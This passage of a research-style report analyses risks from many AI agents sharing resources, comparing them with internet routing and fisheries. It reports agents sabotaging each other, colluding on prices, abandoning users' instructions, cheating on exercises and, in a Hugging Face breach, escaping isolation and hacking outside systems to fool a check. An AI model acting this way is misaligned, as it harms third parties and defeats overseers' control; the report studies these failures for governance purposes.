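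Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical, cheap software, while the same cars with five stations should use varied models that learn. The advice about two stations goes further than the evidence. The result for the simplest group comes from a calculation that assumes each agent independently uses the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by population. If each car had a two-in-seven chance of using a station, the stations would be overloaded about 32% of the time. Real copies of a model may not act independently, as the road and server experiments showed, and they may not have information about the capacity.

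Johnson also calculated that identical agents that learn would do worst under scarcity, because they can all rush in together. So the results do not show that uniform models are safer. The varied agents ran on small, old models that only predicted the next number in a sequence of past demand. Johnson cites another experiment in which larger models did worse at the same game, but the boundary near one half still needs testing with agents that understand what they are competing for. The finding that extra capacity makes herding less dangerous is more secure, because the server experiment also supports it.

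### Agents with conflicting instructions

Agents can also cause harm because their principals want different things. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Each conflict could last up to four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model.

Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents locked each other out of accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs still ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked out the others. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

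All three instructions were reasonable, and any of the agents could have worked alone without conflict. But sabotage is still misconduct, and the results for Mythos 5 suggest that better training can reduce the damage, although it cannot make the instructions compatible. In several runs, Mythos 5's agents agreed to keep whichever version performed best, and the agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions without the users' agreement.

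Agents sometimes cooperate in ways that harm others. Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same goods, with instructions to maximise their own profits. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still matched each other's prices to the penny without one by reading the public listings. A seller who tested such an agent would be pleased with it, even though buyers would pay more.

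*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar collusion. In another experiment, agents competed for cheap computing time, and two of them could repeatedly help each other to the front of the queue while the rest waited. Warnings and instructions to be fair often failed as long as agents gained from unfair behaviour. Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents are not enough, and that the environment has to enforce the rules, for example through audits.

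### The breach of Hugging Face

The largest well-documented case outside a simulation began as a security test. In July 2026 OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents work on hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal server. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

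Hugging Face, the main victim, had nothing to do with the test. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. The agents also got into a customer's program on Modal, a cloud service, and into OpenAI's own research systems. On 4 July, before the attack, their traffic had already put the internal server out of action through simple overuse.

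Many agents had exercises they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the exercises agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon got the answers by cheating, but thought the test would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not help them.

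The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work. One agent with an unusually large budget coordinated hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments likely to ruin those agents' own exercises. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not allow it to harm outside systems, but carried on after another posted "GO". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew soon joined it. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

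The agents were faulty, and their interaction made them more dangerous. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, probably could not have matched some of the group's achievements. But one company ran all the agents and could have stopped them, so the breach did not result from a lack of common rules between deployers. The breach is stronger evidence for making developers test and monitor groups of agents than for letting users of a service write its rules.

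It is unclear how much the agents influenced each other to misbehave. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that the group made individual misconduct worse, but notes that agents probably found the message board because they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may have needed little persuasion. To measure the influence properly, someone would have to give otherwise identical agents the same exercises with and without messages from their peers.

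OpenAI's claims about its safeguards also need outside testing, because they rest on tests the company ran itself after the event. It had left many of the safeguards off during the exercises. OpenAI says that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Staff had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders of the July security response did not understand what this meant.

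The outside investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They did not assess the safeguards. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

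In September 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

In another case that Anderson describes, the agents seemed much less at fault. A hacking group used Anthropic's Claude to divide a spying campaign into tasks that seemed harmless, then gave the tasks to separate Claude agents. A test of any one agent's task might have found nothing wrong. But people had planned the harm, so there would still be someone to identify and hold liable if investigators could reach them.

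### Changing the incentives without knowing the agents

An operator can change what agents gain from misbehaving, even though it cannot inspect every agent's training. In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) argues that this can be enough. A mean field game is a mathematical model of a large population in which each member responds to the combined behavior of the others rather than to particular individuals.

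Graber applies the model to the Hugging Face breach. An agent has a reason to attack only if it believes that the test checks how it got its answer and that attacking could help it alter the record. Let π be the agents' confidence that there is such a check. In the model, no agent attacks if π is below

η / (η + ψ + G),

where η is the danger that agents see in attacking, ψ is how far a single attacker could alter the record, and G is how much more the group could alter it.

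If η = 2, ψ = 1 and G = 3, the threshold is 2/6, or about 33%, so agents that are 50% confident might attack. If the operator protects the record better and reduces ψ and G to 0.5 each, the threshold rises to 2/3, or about 67%, and the same agents leave Hugging Face alone. The operator doesn't need to know how quickly the agents make discoveries or how much they care about helping each other.

The operator still needs to know something about what agents believe, because a penalty won't deter agents that have never heard of it. In this case, the agents were wrong about how the test worked. The model also covers only the hundreds of agents that responded to discoveries, not the few that made them. Graber presents it as a demonstration, based on one incident, that the method is feasible, not as proof that it generally works. Still, the principle would suit a public website, where the operator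 controls the rules but not the visitors' training.

### From simulations to mixed populations

Most of these experiments used copies of one model at a time, often with nearly identical instructions. On a real website, agents come from several developers and act for people with different aims. Anthropic therefore expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

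The road experiment gives a rough idea of how much a mixture of models might help. With the warning, only 4% of GPT-5.4 mini's agents chose the less crowded road on average. For two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figure was 13%. If each model made up a third of the travellers and behaved as before, about 10% would choose that road. The average journey would then last at least

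60 + 160 × (0.10 − 0.50)² ≈ 86 minutes.

This is better than 95 but far from 60, because all three models tend in the same direction. Ezaki and colleagues did not test such a mixture, and the models might respond differently to each other. But the estimate fits Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that different models often make the same mistakes.

Results for one model may not hold for the next, so an operator cannot safely assume that the problem will disappear as models improve. When GPT-5.4 mini had time to reason, the average journey with the warning fell to 70–75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning.

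Mixing different models also doesn't resolve conflicting instructions. Being copies of one model did not stop the agents in Anthropic's experiment from sabotaging each other. A mixture might make the conflict worse, because a truce requires every side to accept it. Nobody yet knows what Mythos 5 would do if it shared the program with two agents as combative as Opus 4.6. Varied information or staggered timing can reduce crowding by making agents act differently, but resolving a conflict requires a shared decision about whose instructions come first.

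The simulations show that agents can serve their own principals well but produce bad results as a group, and they are an inexpensive way to compare remedies. They cannot be used to estimate how often such harm occurs in practice, because researchers deliberately made the resources scarce or the instructions incompatible. An actual booking site may have plenty of spare capacity on most days.

### Data that could settle the question

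Operators could start by examining incidents that involve agents from several deployers. For each incident, they would need to know which model each agent ran on, whom it acted for, and whether it had broken a rule or exceeded its authority. Investigators could then rerun the incident in a copy of the system with one agent removed or replaced. If this usually prevented the harm, better agents would be the main remedy. If the harm usually recurred whichever agent they removed or replaced, operators would need to change the rules or capacity of the whole system.

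Studying only incidents would give a distorted picture because it leaves out the days when nothing goes wrong. Operators would also have to record ordinary traffic, including how close they were to capacity. They could then see whether refusals and breakdowns become more common as more agents run on the same model, even when total traffic stays the same. A new model release would be a useful comparison, since many agents change their behaviour at once while the website stays the same.

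An operator could also run an experiment. For example, a booking site could show every agent the same free slots on randomly chosen days and show different agents different slots on the other days. If agents completed more bookings when they saw different slots, with similar traffic, crowding was part of the problem. The site could do this without identifying anyone. To find out whether agents built on the same model caused the crowding, it would need deployers to disclose which models they use.

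## Will firms adopt protections that mainly benefit others? Evidence from internet routing

The booking-site experiment would depend on deployers disclosing which models they use, and the disclosure would mainly help others. Many of the measures that make an agent safe to share a website with also mainly help others. For example, a developer that trains its agent to send fewer requests pays for the training, but the site and its other visitors benefit.

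The main views on governing agents differ over whether developers need pressure to adopt protections that mainly benefit others. Operators who rely on self-defence still need most developers to label their agents honestly and slow them down on request. Rules that participants write bind only those who join. People who prefer access conditions or liability expect voluntary adoption to stall.

For decades, engineers have urged the owners of independent internet networks to adopt two protections. Use of origin validation, which protects a network's own addresses from impostors, has grown steadily, while use of source-address filtering, which protects outsiders from the network's customers, has barely changed in 20 years.

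### How one network can divert another's traffic

The internet joins separately owned networks, such as those of phone companies, universities and cloud providers. There were roughly 65,000 of them in 2019, based on coverage figures in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019). Each network announces to its neighbours which internet addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcement on to their own neighbours, until distant networks can send data to those addresses. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) sets the format for these announcements. If a router receives two routes to an address, it uses the one that covers the smaller block of addresses. BGP does not check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces.

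On 16 June 2026, India's government ordered a temporary block on the messaging app Telegram to combat exam fraud. Madory (2026), in *When Local Blocks Go Global*, used data from the network-monitoring company Kentik to reconstruct what followed. At 07:17 UTC, the Indian carrier Rcom began announcing Telegram's addresses as its own, so that data meant for Telegram would go to Rcom, which discarded it. Rcom probably meant the announcement to stay in India, but the carrier that connects Rcom to the rest of the internet passed it on, and some people in other countries lost access to Telegram. Telegram responded by announcing smaller blocks of the same addresses, which routers choose over larger ones. At 16:14, Rcom began announcing those smaller blocks too.

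The incident could have been much worse, but the false route for one of the blocks reached only 1.6% of Kentik's sources. Madory thinks it spread so little because Telegram had published signed records of its routes, and most international carriers rejected announcements that contradicted them.

### Who benefits from each protection

Those records are part of the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record that names the network allowed to announce it. Other networks can then compare each announcement with the records. An announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if it conflicts with one, and "not found" if no record covers its addresses. Origin validation means making this comparison and rejecting invalid routes.

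Companies that publish route records and carriers that check them both have selfish reasons to take part. Telegram's records kept its service running for most of its users abroad, and a carrier that checks routes keeps its own customers' data from being misrouted. Madory gives the example of Twitter, which published records for all its routes after a provider in Myanmar diverted its traffic in February 2021. A year later a Russian provider made the same mistake, and the records greatly limited the damage.

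Source-address filtering deals with a different weakness. Every packet of data carries its sender's address, and a computer can easily put in somebody else's. An attacker can send small requests to public servers using a victim's address, and the servers will send their much larger replies to the victim. *Peer(ing) Pressure* (Collier and Clayton, 2024) reports that a 76-byte request to a time server can produce a 46,800-byte reply, more than 600 times as large. A network can stop its customers from doing this by discarding any packets they send with an address that isn't theirs. Two engineers published a recommendation to do this in 1998.

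The filter does not protect the network that installs it, which can still receive such attacks from elsewhere. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) says that the operator bears the cost while the rest of the internet benefits. An engineer whom Collier and Clayton interviewed asked, "why would you fix it? Because it doesn't damage you". Some hosting companies may charge extra for letting customers forge addresses.

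Getting networks to filter their customers' traffic is harder than the problem in Kunreuther and Heal's model, where protection at least removed the buyer's own weakness. A network loses nothing when its customers attack strangers, so it gains nothing from filtering, even if every other network already filters. Early adopters therefore don't give the others a reason to join. A developer deciding whether to make its agent gentler on other people's websites is in much the same position, unless customers or websites reward it for doing so.

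### Adoption since 2005

The share of internet address space with signed records has grown 2.5 to 3 times since 2019, according to Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025). APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 60.3% of routes under IPv4, the older address system, were valid by February 2026, about six percentage points more than a year earlier. Another 37.7% had no record, and 2.0% were invalid.

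A signed record helps only if a network on the path checks it, and checking has lagged behind signing. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* cites measurements in which only 12.3% of networks had full protection from origin validation and 36.2% did not validate at all.

Source-address filtering is much older but has made much less progress. Collier and Clayton describe a 2005 study that estimated that about a quarter of networks still allowed forged addresses. Internet Society (2013) also put the figure at about 25%. Luckie and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the networks tested in the year to August 2019 did not filter, and that filtering had not measurably increased in a decade. In November 2026, *State of IP Spoofing*, from the San Diego research centre CAIDA, showed that 202 of 777 networks (26%) let at least some forged packets out. CAIDA runs the tests with the help of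 volunteers.

*Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports far less filtering. In January 2026, the researchers found no outgoing filtering in 85.8% of 2,648 IPv4 networks and consistent filtering in only 11.0%. However, one of their methods can detect only networks that fail to filter, so their sample exaggerates the problem. CAIDA's volunteer tests probably understate it, because many of the volunteers are engineers checking their own work. The true level is uncertain, but 21 years of broadly similar volunteer tests show no sign of improvement.

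### Pressure from large carriers and registries

Large carriers have done much to make signing worthwhile, because each one that rejects invalid routes makes a signed record more valuable to whoever publishes it. Sparkle, a global carrier, began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, as Deutsche Telekom and Bell Canada already did, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that invalid routes now rarely spread beyond a third of the internet.

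But the carriers reject only routes that contradict a record. They still accept routes without one, so a network that does nothing keeps all its connections. This is less strict than the bulk email rules, under which Google and Yahoo could reject mail from senders who did not comply.

A central registry can move much faster. Between April and July 2026, the share of China's routes with signed records rose from 4% to 81% because the national registry, CNNIC, published records for the country's main internet companies. One signed file grew from 69 authorisations to 19,975. North Korea has signed all its routes, while South Korea, whose networks are far more advanced, still has almost none signed, so lack of skill evidently isn't the only obstacle. Signing also carries some risk. Kentik notes that North Korea cut itself off from the internet through a mistake in one of its records.

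Easier tools have also helped adoption. A newer kind of record, called ASPA, lists the carriers that a network uses, which helps other networks detect false paths. *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review* reports that the number of networks with an ASPA record rose from 87 to 556 in 2025, when the registry for Europe and the Middle East made the records easy to publish. That was still about 0.5% of networks. The share had reached 2.5% by July 2026, according to Ipregistry.

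### Promises, public lists and weekly detective work

None of this did much for source-address filtering, which relied mostly on appeals to conscience. In 2014 the Internet Society, a non-profit that advocates for an open internet, began to promote the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a set of good practices that networks promise to follow. Source-address filtering is one of the recommended practices.

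Luckie and colleagues found that members' promises did not reliably predict what they did. Of the member networks that members had probably tested themselves, 11% let forged packets out, compared with 25% of those that visitors to the network had probably tested and 22% of networks in general. Perhaps members tested the parts of their networks that they had already fixed. A developer who tests its own agent and publishes the result could likewise test the parts it has already fixed.

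The comparison has since become more favourable to MANRS. Wang and colleagues found consistent filtering in 37.5% of member networks and 10.1% of others, although careful networks may be more likely to join. More than half of the members still showed no filtering, and only 1.6% of all networks belong to MANRS. Participants helped write its rules, as Ostrom recommended, but its monitoring is weak. The Internet Society's *Community Survey Results* (2026) announced plans for a review to make the requirements clearer and easier to audit.

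Between 2016 and 2018, CAIDA's researchers sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test, with no measurable effect. In April 2018 they began naming such networks each month on engineers' mailing lists to embarrass them into filtering, and the number of fixes they detected doubled from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. There was no control group, and in Brazil, where almost a quarter of the fixes took place, a national programme was also training engineers. Some networks do not seem to respond to being named. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025) still listed ACS-INTERNET, nine years after CAIDA first detected the problem there in September 2016. The March 2026 report recorded a fix.

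A more organised campaign started in April 2021. Every Monday, Clayton, a Cambridge academic, posts a short list of the previous week's largest and fastest attacks. Engineers at big carriers trace the forged packets back through each network to their source, then press the company responsible to filter them. Collier and Clayton report that the share of denial-of-service attacks (which flood a victim with traffic) that use forged addresses has since fallen from about half to about a third.

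That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share would also have fallen from a half to a third if the number of forged attacks had stayed the same while other attacks doubled, and other attacks did increase. Better evidence comes from February 2022, when a Russian carrier acted against one hosting company and several attack-for-hire services became less powerful at the same time. The campaign probably helped, but it depended on engineers who had known each other since the 1990s, and one of them, Tom Scholl, did an exceptional share of the work.

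Before the campaign, Google had complained to carriers on its own. Some responded by blocking forged packets sent to Google while letting them through to everyone else. Agent developers could do something similar by preventing their agents from causing problems on Amazon while ignoring complaints from the owners of small websites.

Governments have put little pressure on networks to filter. From 2014 to 2016, the US National Science Foundation encouraged universities that applied for certain network grants to deal with forged addresses. Only 4 of the 22 winners that Luckie and colleagues examined ran the recommended test while preparing their applications, and the researchers saw no effect on filtering. They also heard that the US government had dropped a filtering requirement for its cloud suppliers after the suppliers objected that it was "too hard to implement". This is only an anecdote,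 but if it is true, the government never tried the most obvious form of procurement pressure.

Luckie and colleagues think the best remedy is for equipment makers to turn filtering on by default. Many engineers believe they have installed filters everywhere, but new equipment arrives without them and creates gaps. If filtering were on by default, even busy or careless operators would protect others without having to set it up.

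### How much partial adoption helps

Origin validation can protect people whose own networks don't use it, because a carrier that rejects false routes doesn't pass them on to the small networks that buy connections from it. But a network that validates can still be harmed if its carrier doesn't. If a small network rejects Rcom's false route but its carrier accepts it, the small network hands its Telegram traffic to the carrier, which sends it to Rcom anyway. *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) warns that limited adoption can cause this kind of collateral damage to networks that validate, which weakens their reason to do so. Adoption by a few large carriers therefore matters more than adoption by thousands of small networks.

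Even full adoption would leave a gap. Origin validation is good at catching mistakes like Rcom's, but it checks only which network an announcement claims to start from. Ipregistry points out that an attacker can give the rightful network's number as the origin, and the false route then counts as valid.

With source-address filtering, partial adoption gives others much less protection, because attackers can move to networks that don't filter. If 99% of 65,000 networks filtered perfectly, attackers could still use the other 650. By Collier and Clayton's figures, a server in any one of them sending forged requests at one gigabit a second could direct about 500 gigabits a second at a victim. However, closing a popular permissive host can disrupt many attackers for a while, because they share tips about such hosts and tend to gather at the same few.

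Harm from agents can follow either pattern. If the developers behind half of a website's agent traffic cut their requests by half, the load from agents drops by a quarter, at least until other agents use the spare capacity. But someone who plants malicious instructions on a web page needs only one popular agent that follows them. If 90% of developers adopted protections, that could help an overloaded site a lot but do very little for the victims of a determined attacker.

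### What agent developers do voluntarily

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. The pattern resembles the one in routing. Developers mostly document what their customers ask for, and far fewer document practices that help websites or the public:

| Published practice | Main beneficiaries | Number of agents |
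|---|---|---|
| Compliance with at least one security or privacy standard | Customers | 25 of 30 |
| A stable name and internet addresses by which sites can recognise the agent | Websites | 7 of 30 |
| A statement that the developer's crawlers obey robots.txt | Websites | 6 of 30 |
| Safety testing by a third party | Customers and the public | 3 of 30 |

Six agents presented themselves as the Chrome browser and used home or local internet addresses, so they looked like human visitors. Browser Use's developer advertised that the agent could get past anti-bot systems. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, the method behind Web Bot Auth. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were missing information.

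The Index is a record of documents, so it can't show how agents behave. Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement about robots.txt or other ways of dealing with websites for 16 of the 30 agents, but some of those agents may still behave well. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies made substantive comments.

Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues tested how AI search services behave by asking them questions about pages on two websites the researchers had built (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Each page had its own address and contained a unique code, so the researchers could match every request in their logs to a service, even if the request was disguised. They also deliberately made the sites return errors.

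| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies itself | Yes | Yes | No, it looks like an ordinary browser |
| Reads robots.txt | No | Yes, within the hour before 99.9% of page requests | No |
| Typical requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests after a temporary server error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Requests when a page is forbidden or missing | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |

None of the services acted on Retry-After, an instruction overloaded servers send to specify how long visitors should wait. xAI's requests came from more than a thousand networks, so they would be hard to limit by address.

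The test sites' robots.txt files allowed access to every page, so Chen and colleagues did not catch any service entering a forbidden one. They based their conclusion on the finding that OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers never requested the file. OpenAI's own documentation supports this conclusion, at least for OpenAI, by stating that robots.txt "may not apply" when a user has asked for the page. The experiment also covered only services that read pages, and agents that buy things or write code may behave differently.

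Self-interest explains most of these results. Signing its requests can help ChatGPT Agent get past a site's defences, whereas obeying robots.txt could only block OpenAI's fetcher. All three companies reuse a page fetched for one user to answer questions from others, which spares the website some requests and saves the companies money. Anthropic is the exception, since reading robots.txt can only reduce the number of pages it fetches. Some developers will evidently protect others without being forced to, but a website gains little from Anthropic's restraint if xAI sends six requests for every question.

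Restraint may also weaken when it means giving up more. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites research which found that bots obey stricter robots.txt rules less often than lenient ones. That research mostly concerned crawlers that collect training data, which have more to lose from a strict rule than an agent that needs only one page.

### Where the comparison fails

Agents have a large advantage over routing because far fewer companies need persuading. Nearly all 30 agents in the Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If those three trained their models to read robots.txt and wait when a server signals them to, the change could reach thousands of deployers who had never thought about it, much as a new default in routers would. Deployers could still override this behavior with their own software, and anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it.

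The number of agent deployers is a disadvantage because new ones can appear at any moment. A new network, by contrast, needs a number and addresses from a registry, and at least one existing network must agree to connect it. Clayton's Monday list works because people can trace forged packets, one neighbouring network at a time, to a company with an engineer they can phone. Anyone can start or copy an agent in seconds without registering it, and if it uses a home internet connection, there may be nobody to phone. Public lists and professional pride are therefore more likely to influence the large developers than the people who deploy agents.

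A filter is also much easier to check than an agent. If a forged packet gets out, the filter has failed. Testing whether an agent obeys robots.txt can be almost as simple, but no single test can show that it will resist every malicious instruction. Developers could sincerely promise to make their agents safe and still disagree about whether they had done so.

Developers have an incentive to prevent hijacking because a hijacked agent may steal its own user's data, so protecting customers partly protects strangers too. Network owners never had a similar incentive to prevent forgery. Developers should therefore do more voluntarily against hijacking than against overload. Even so, Staufer and colleagues found documented defences against prompt injection for only seven of the 30 agents.

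Agents are also spreading much faster than networks adopted either protection. At six percentage points a year, the remaining IPv4 routes would take more than six years to get signed records. Chen and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure showing that page fetches triggered by users of AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold in 2025.

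## Can total use be capped and divided? Evidence from fisheries

If too few developers limit their use voluntarily, someone could cap total use and give each user a fixed share. Governments have managed some fisheries this way since the late 1970s, which has produced decades of results. Quotas for agents make sense only if someone can determine how much use is safe, measure what each user takes, and keep out those who have no share. The fisheries studies do not discuss software, so the comparisons with agents are inferences.

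### Why a cap alone starts a race

Under open access, anyone may fish and keep the catch. The usual first remedy is a total allowable catch (TAC), a limit on how much the whole fleet may take in a season. The fishery closes once the fleet reaches that limit.

Suppose ten boats share a TAC of 1,000 tonnes and each catches 10 tonnes a day. The season lasts ten days, and each boat gets 100 tonnes, worth £1,000 a tonne after running costs. One skipper then spends £40,000 a season on a bigger engine and catches 20 tonnes a day. The fleet now reaches the cap in about nine days, by which time that skipper has 182 tonnes, worth an extra £82,000, and each of the others has 91. Even the last skipper to buy a bigger engine gains from it, because a boat with the old engine would get only 53 tonnes if the other nine had upgraded. Once all ten have bought one, the season lasts five days and each boat is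 back to 100 tonnes, but the fleet is spending £400,000 a season on engines without catching any more fish.

An individual transferable quota (ITQ) removes the reason to race. Each boat owns a percentage of the TAC, here 10%, and can catch its 100 tonnes at any time in the season, so a bigger engine brings it no more fish. A skipper with high costs can sell or lease quota to one with lower costs. ITQs are the best-known kind of "catch share", a term that also covers quotas held by groups such as cooperatives.

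In some areas off Alaska, boats racing to catch halibut used up the limit in under a week, according to Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017). *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) compared each of 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that had not, before and after the change. On average, catch shares made seasons longer.

However, a few seasons became shorter, mostly for cheaper fish that boats catch alongside more valuable species. The same researchers describe their surprise at this in *Slowing the race to fish*. In New England, the cod season lengthened while the haddock season shortened (Birkenbach 2018, *More Value From the Same Fish*). A boat that spreads out its valuable catch may have to catch the rest in less time.

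The economic gains also vary. *Quantifying the economic effects of different fishery management regimes* (Liese and Crosson, 2023) compared two similar fisheries in the south-eastern United States and found that the one with ITQs generated much more profit. But *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues) re-examined the 39 fisheries and found mixed evidence that catch shares raised fish prices.

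Agents can race too, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with a crowded queue. Reserved places would have made most of their 2.4 million requests pointless. But the haddock season suggests that limits on one kind of request may change how agents use another.

### Did quotas prevent collapse?

*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) examined 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. It counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest recorded catch up to then. By this measure, about 27% of the fisheries were collapsed in 2003, but the rate among the 121 with individual transferable quotas (ITQs) was roughly half that of the rest. Each additional year under ITQs appeared to lower the chance of collapse by about half a percentage point, enough to cancel the worldwide upward trend. By the paper's estimate, only 9% of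 fisheries would have been collapsed in 2003 if all had adopted ITQs in 1970.

However, the 121 ITQ fisheries were not a random sample. Suppose ITQs have no effect, but only countries that police their waters well adopt them. If 15% of fisheries collapse in those countries and 30% elsewhere, ITQs will appear to halve the rate of collapse. This selection bias can also make ITQs look less effective than they are, if governments adopt them when a stock is already failing. The result held up when Costello and colleagues tried to remove the bias by comparing ITQ fisheries with others in the same ecosystems or for the same kinds of fish, and by following each fishery over time.

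Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, still doubted that it showed cause and effect. They found that the fisheries that later adopted quotas had already been developing differently. These fisheries tended to be in richer and more democratic countries, and in 1975 only 5% of them involved highly migratory fish, compared with 27% of the others. Isaksen and Richter controlled for differences between countries and used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes fishing quotas more likely but affects the fish only through those quotas. Their instrument was each country's use of quotas in other fields, such as forestry and pollution. This choice is questionable because a country that looks after its forests may also look after its fish in ways other than quotas.

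They concluded that quotas lower the probability of collapse by around 7–8%, but that the effect takes about a decade to appear. Quotas worked better where the law strongly protected ownership and where the fish were valuable and grew quickly.

Both studies rely mainly on catches, which can mislead. If a government cuts a TAC by 95% to let a stock recover, the fishery may count as collapsed while the fish multiply. Isaksen and Richter repeated their analysis with biomass, the total weight of the fish, for the few stocks with such data. The pattern was similar but not statistically significant.

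Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues (2012), in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, used assessments of 345 stocks, mostly to see how closely each fishery kept to its own targets between 2000 and 2004. The frequency of over-exploitation depended heavily on whether there was a cap:

| How managers limited fishing | Stocks with over-exploitation |
|---|---|
| A cap divided into catch shares | 9% |
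| A cap on the whole fleet only | 13% |
| Limits on effort, such as days at sea | 41% |

Selection bias could affect these figures too, and region mattered more than any other factor examined. But the figures differ far more between fisheries with and without a cap than between fisheries with divided and undivided caps. Dividing the cap mainly kept catches closer to the quota from year to year. Neither capping nor dividing had a detectable effect on biomass. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, a study of bottom-dwelling fish off western North America, likewise found that several ways of dividing a cap can work if the cap follows scientific advice and officials enforce it.

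An operator worried only about overload should therefore start by capping total use. Dividing the cap into shares matters more for fairness between users and for preventing a race to use it up.

### How hard it is to set a safe total

Fishers can obey a quota and still overfish if the quota is too high. Melnychuk (2016) looked at 167 stocks under individual quotas and found that 94% had catches below the quota or no more than 10% above it, but only two-thirds met their targets for biomass and exploitation.

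Scientists can't count the fish in a stock directly, so they estimate its size with models that may have more than 40 parameters and settings. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) compared past estimates for 230 stocks with the latest estimates for the same years. On average, the older assessments overstated the size of the stock, relative to its historical peak, by 11.5%, and 17% of assessments overstated it by more than half.

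The errors were largest for overfished stocks, where accuracy matters most. These stocks often appeared to be recovering until later assessments showed they had not. After adjusting for these errors, Edgar and colleagues estimated that 24 of the 230 stocks had collapsed, rather than 13. The later estimates also come from models and may be wrong too. For healthy stocks, the older estimates tended to be too low.

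A simple model shows how a modest error can ruin a fishery. Let S be the stock in thousands of tonnes, and let it grow each year by

0.4S(1 − S/1,000).

The stock grows fastest when S is 500, adding 100 a year, so the fleet can take 100 a year forever. But if S is really 400, the stock adds only 96, and the same catch reduces it to 396. Nobody would notice a decline of 1%. A smaller stock grows more slowly, however, so the losses speed up. After ten years 338 remain, and the fish run out in the 22nd year unless someone lowers the cap.

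A server is much easier to manage than a fishery. The operator can send it test traffic, find the load at which responses slow down, and set the cap just below it. If the cap turns out to be wrong, the operator can correct it in minutes. Capacity also renews at once, so a surge at noon does not leave less for the evening unless something has crashed. The operator can also add capacity by buying more servers, an option fisheries don't have.

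The attention of volunteers who maintain open-source software is more like a fish stock. If agents send more contributions than the volunteers can review, some volunteers may quit, leaving less capacity for the following year. The number of contributions is a poor measure of reviewers' workload, because one plausible but faulty change can take longer to review than 20 obviously bad ones. A project could cap the number of open contributions, but it would have to guess the cap and lower it when reviewers fell behind.

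For security, there may be no safe total. *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* found a similar problem with North Sea cod, where no catch was completely safe because even a ban on fishing left a notable risk. Catching less cod still reduces the danger, but a cap on agents' requests would hardly reduce the danger from hidden instructions, because one message can be enough to cause harm.

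### Who gets the shares

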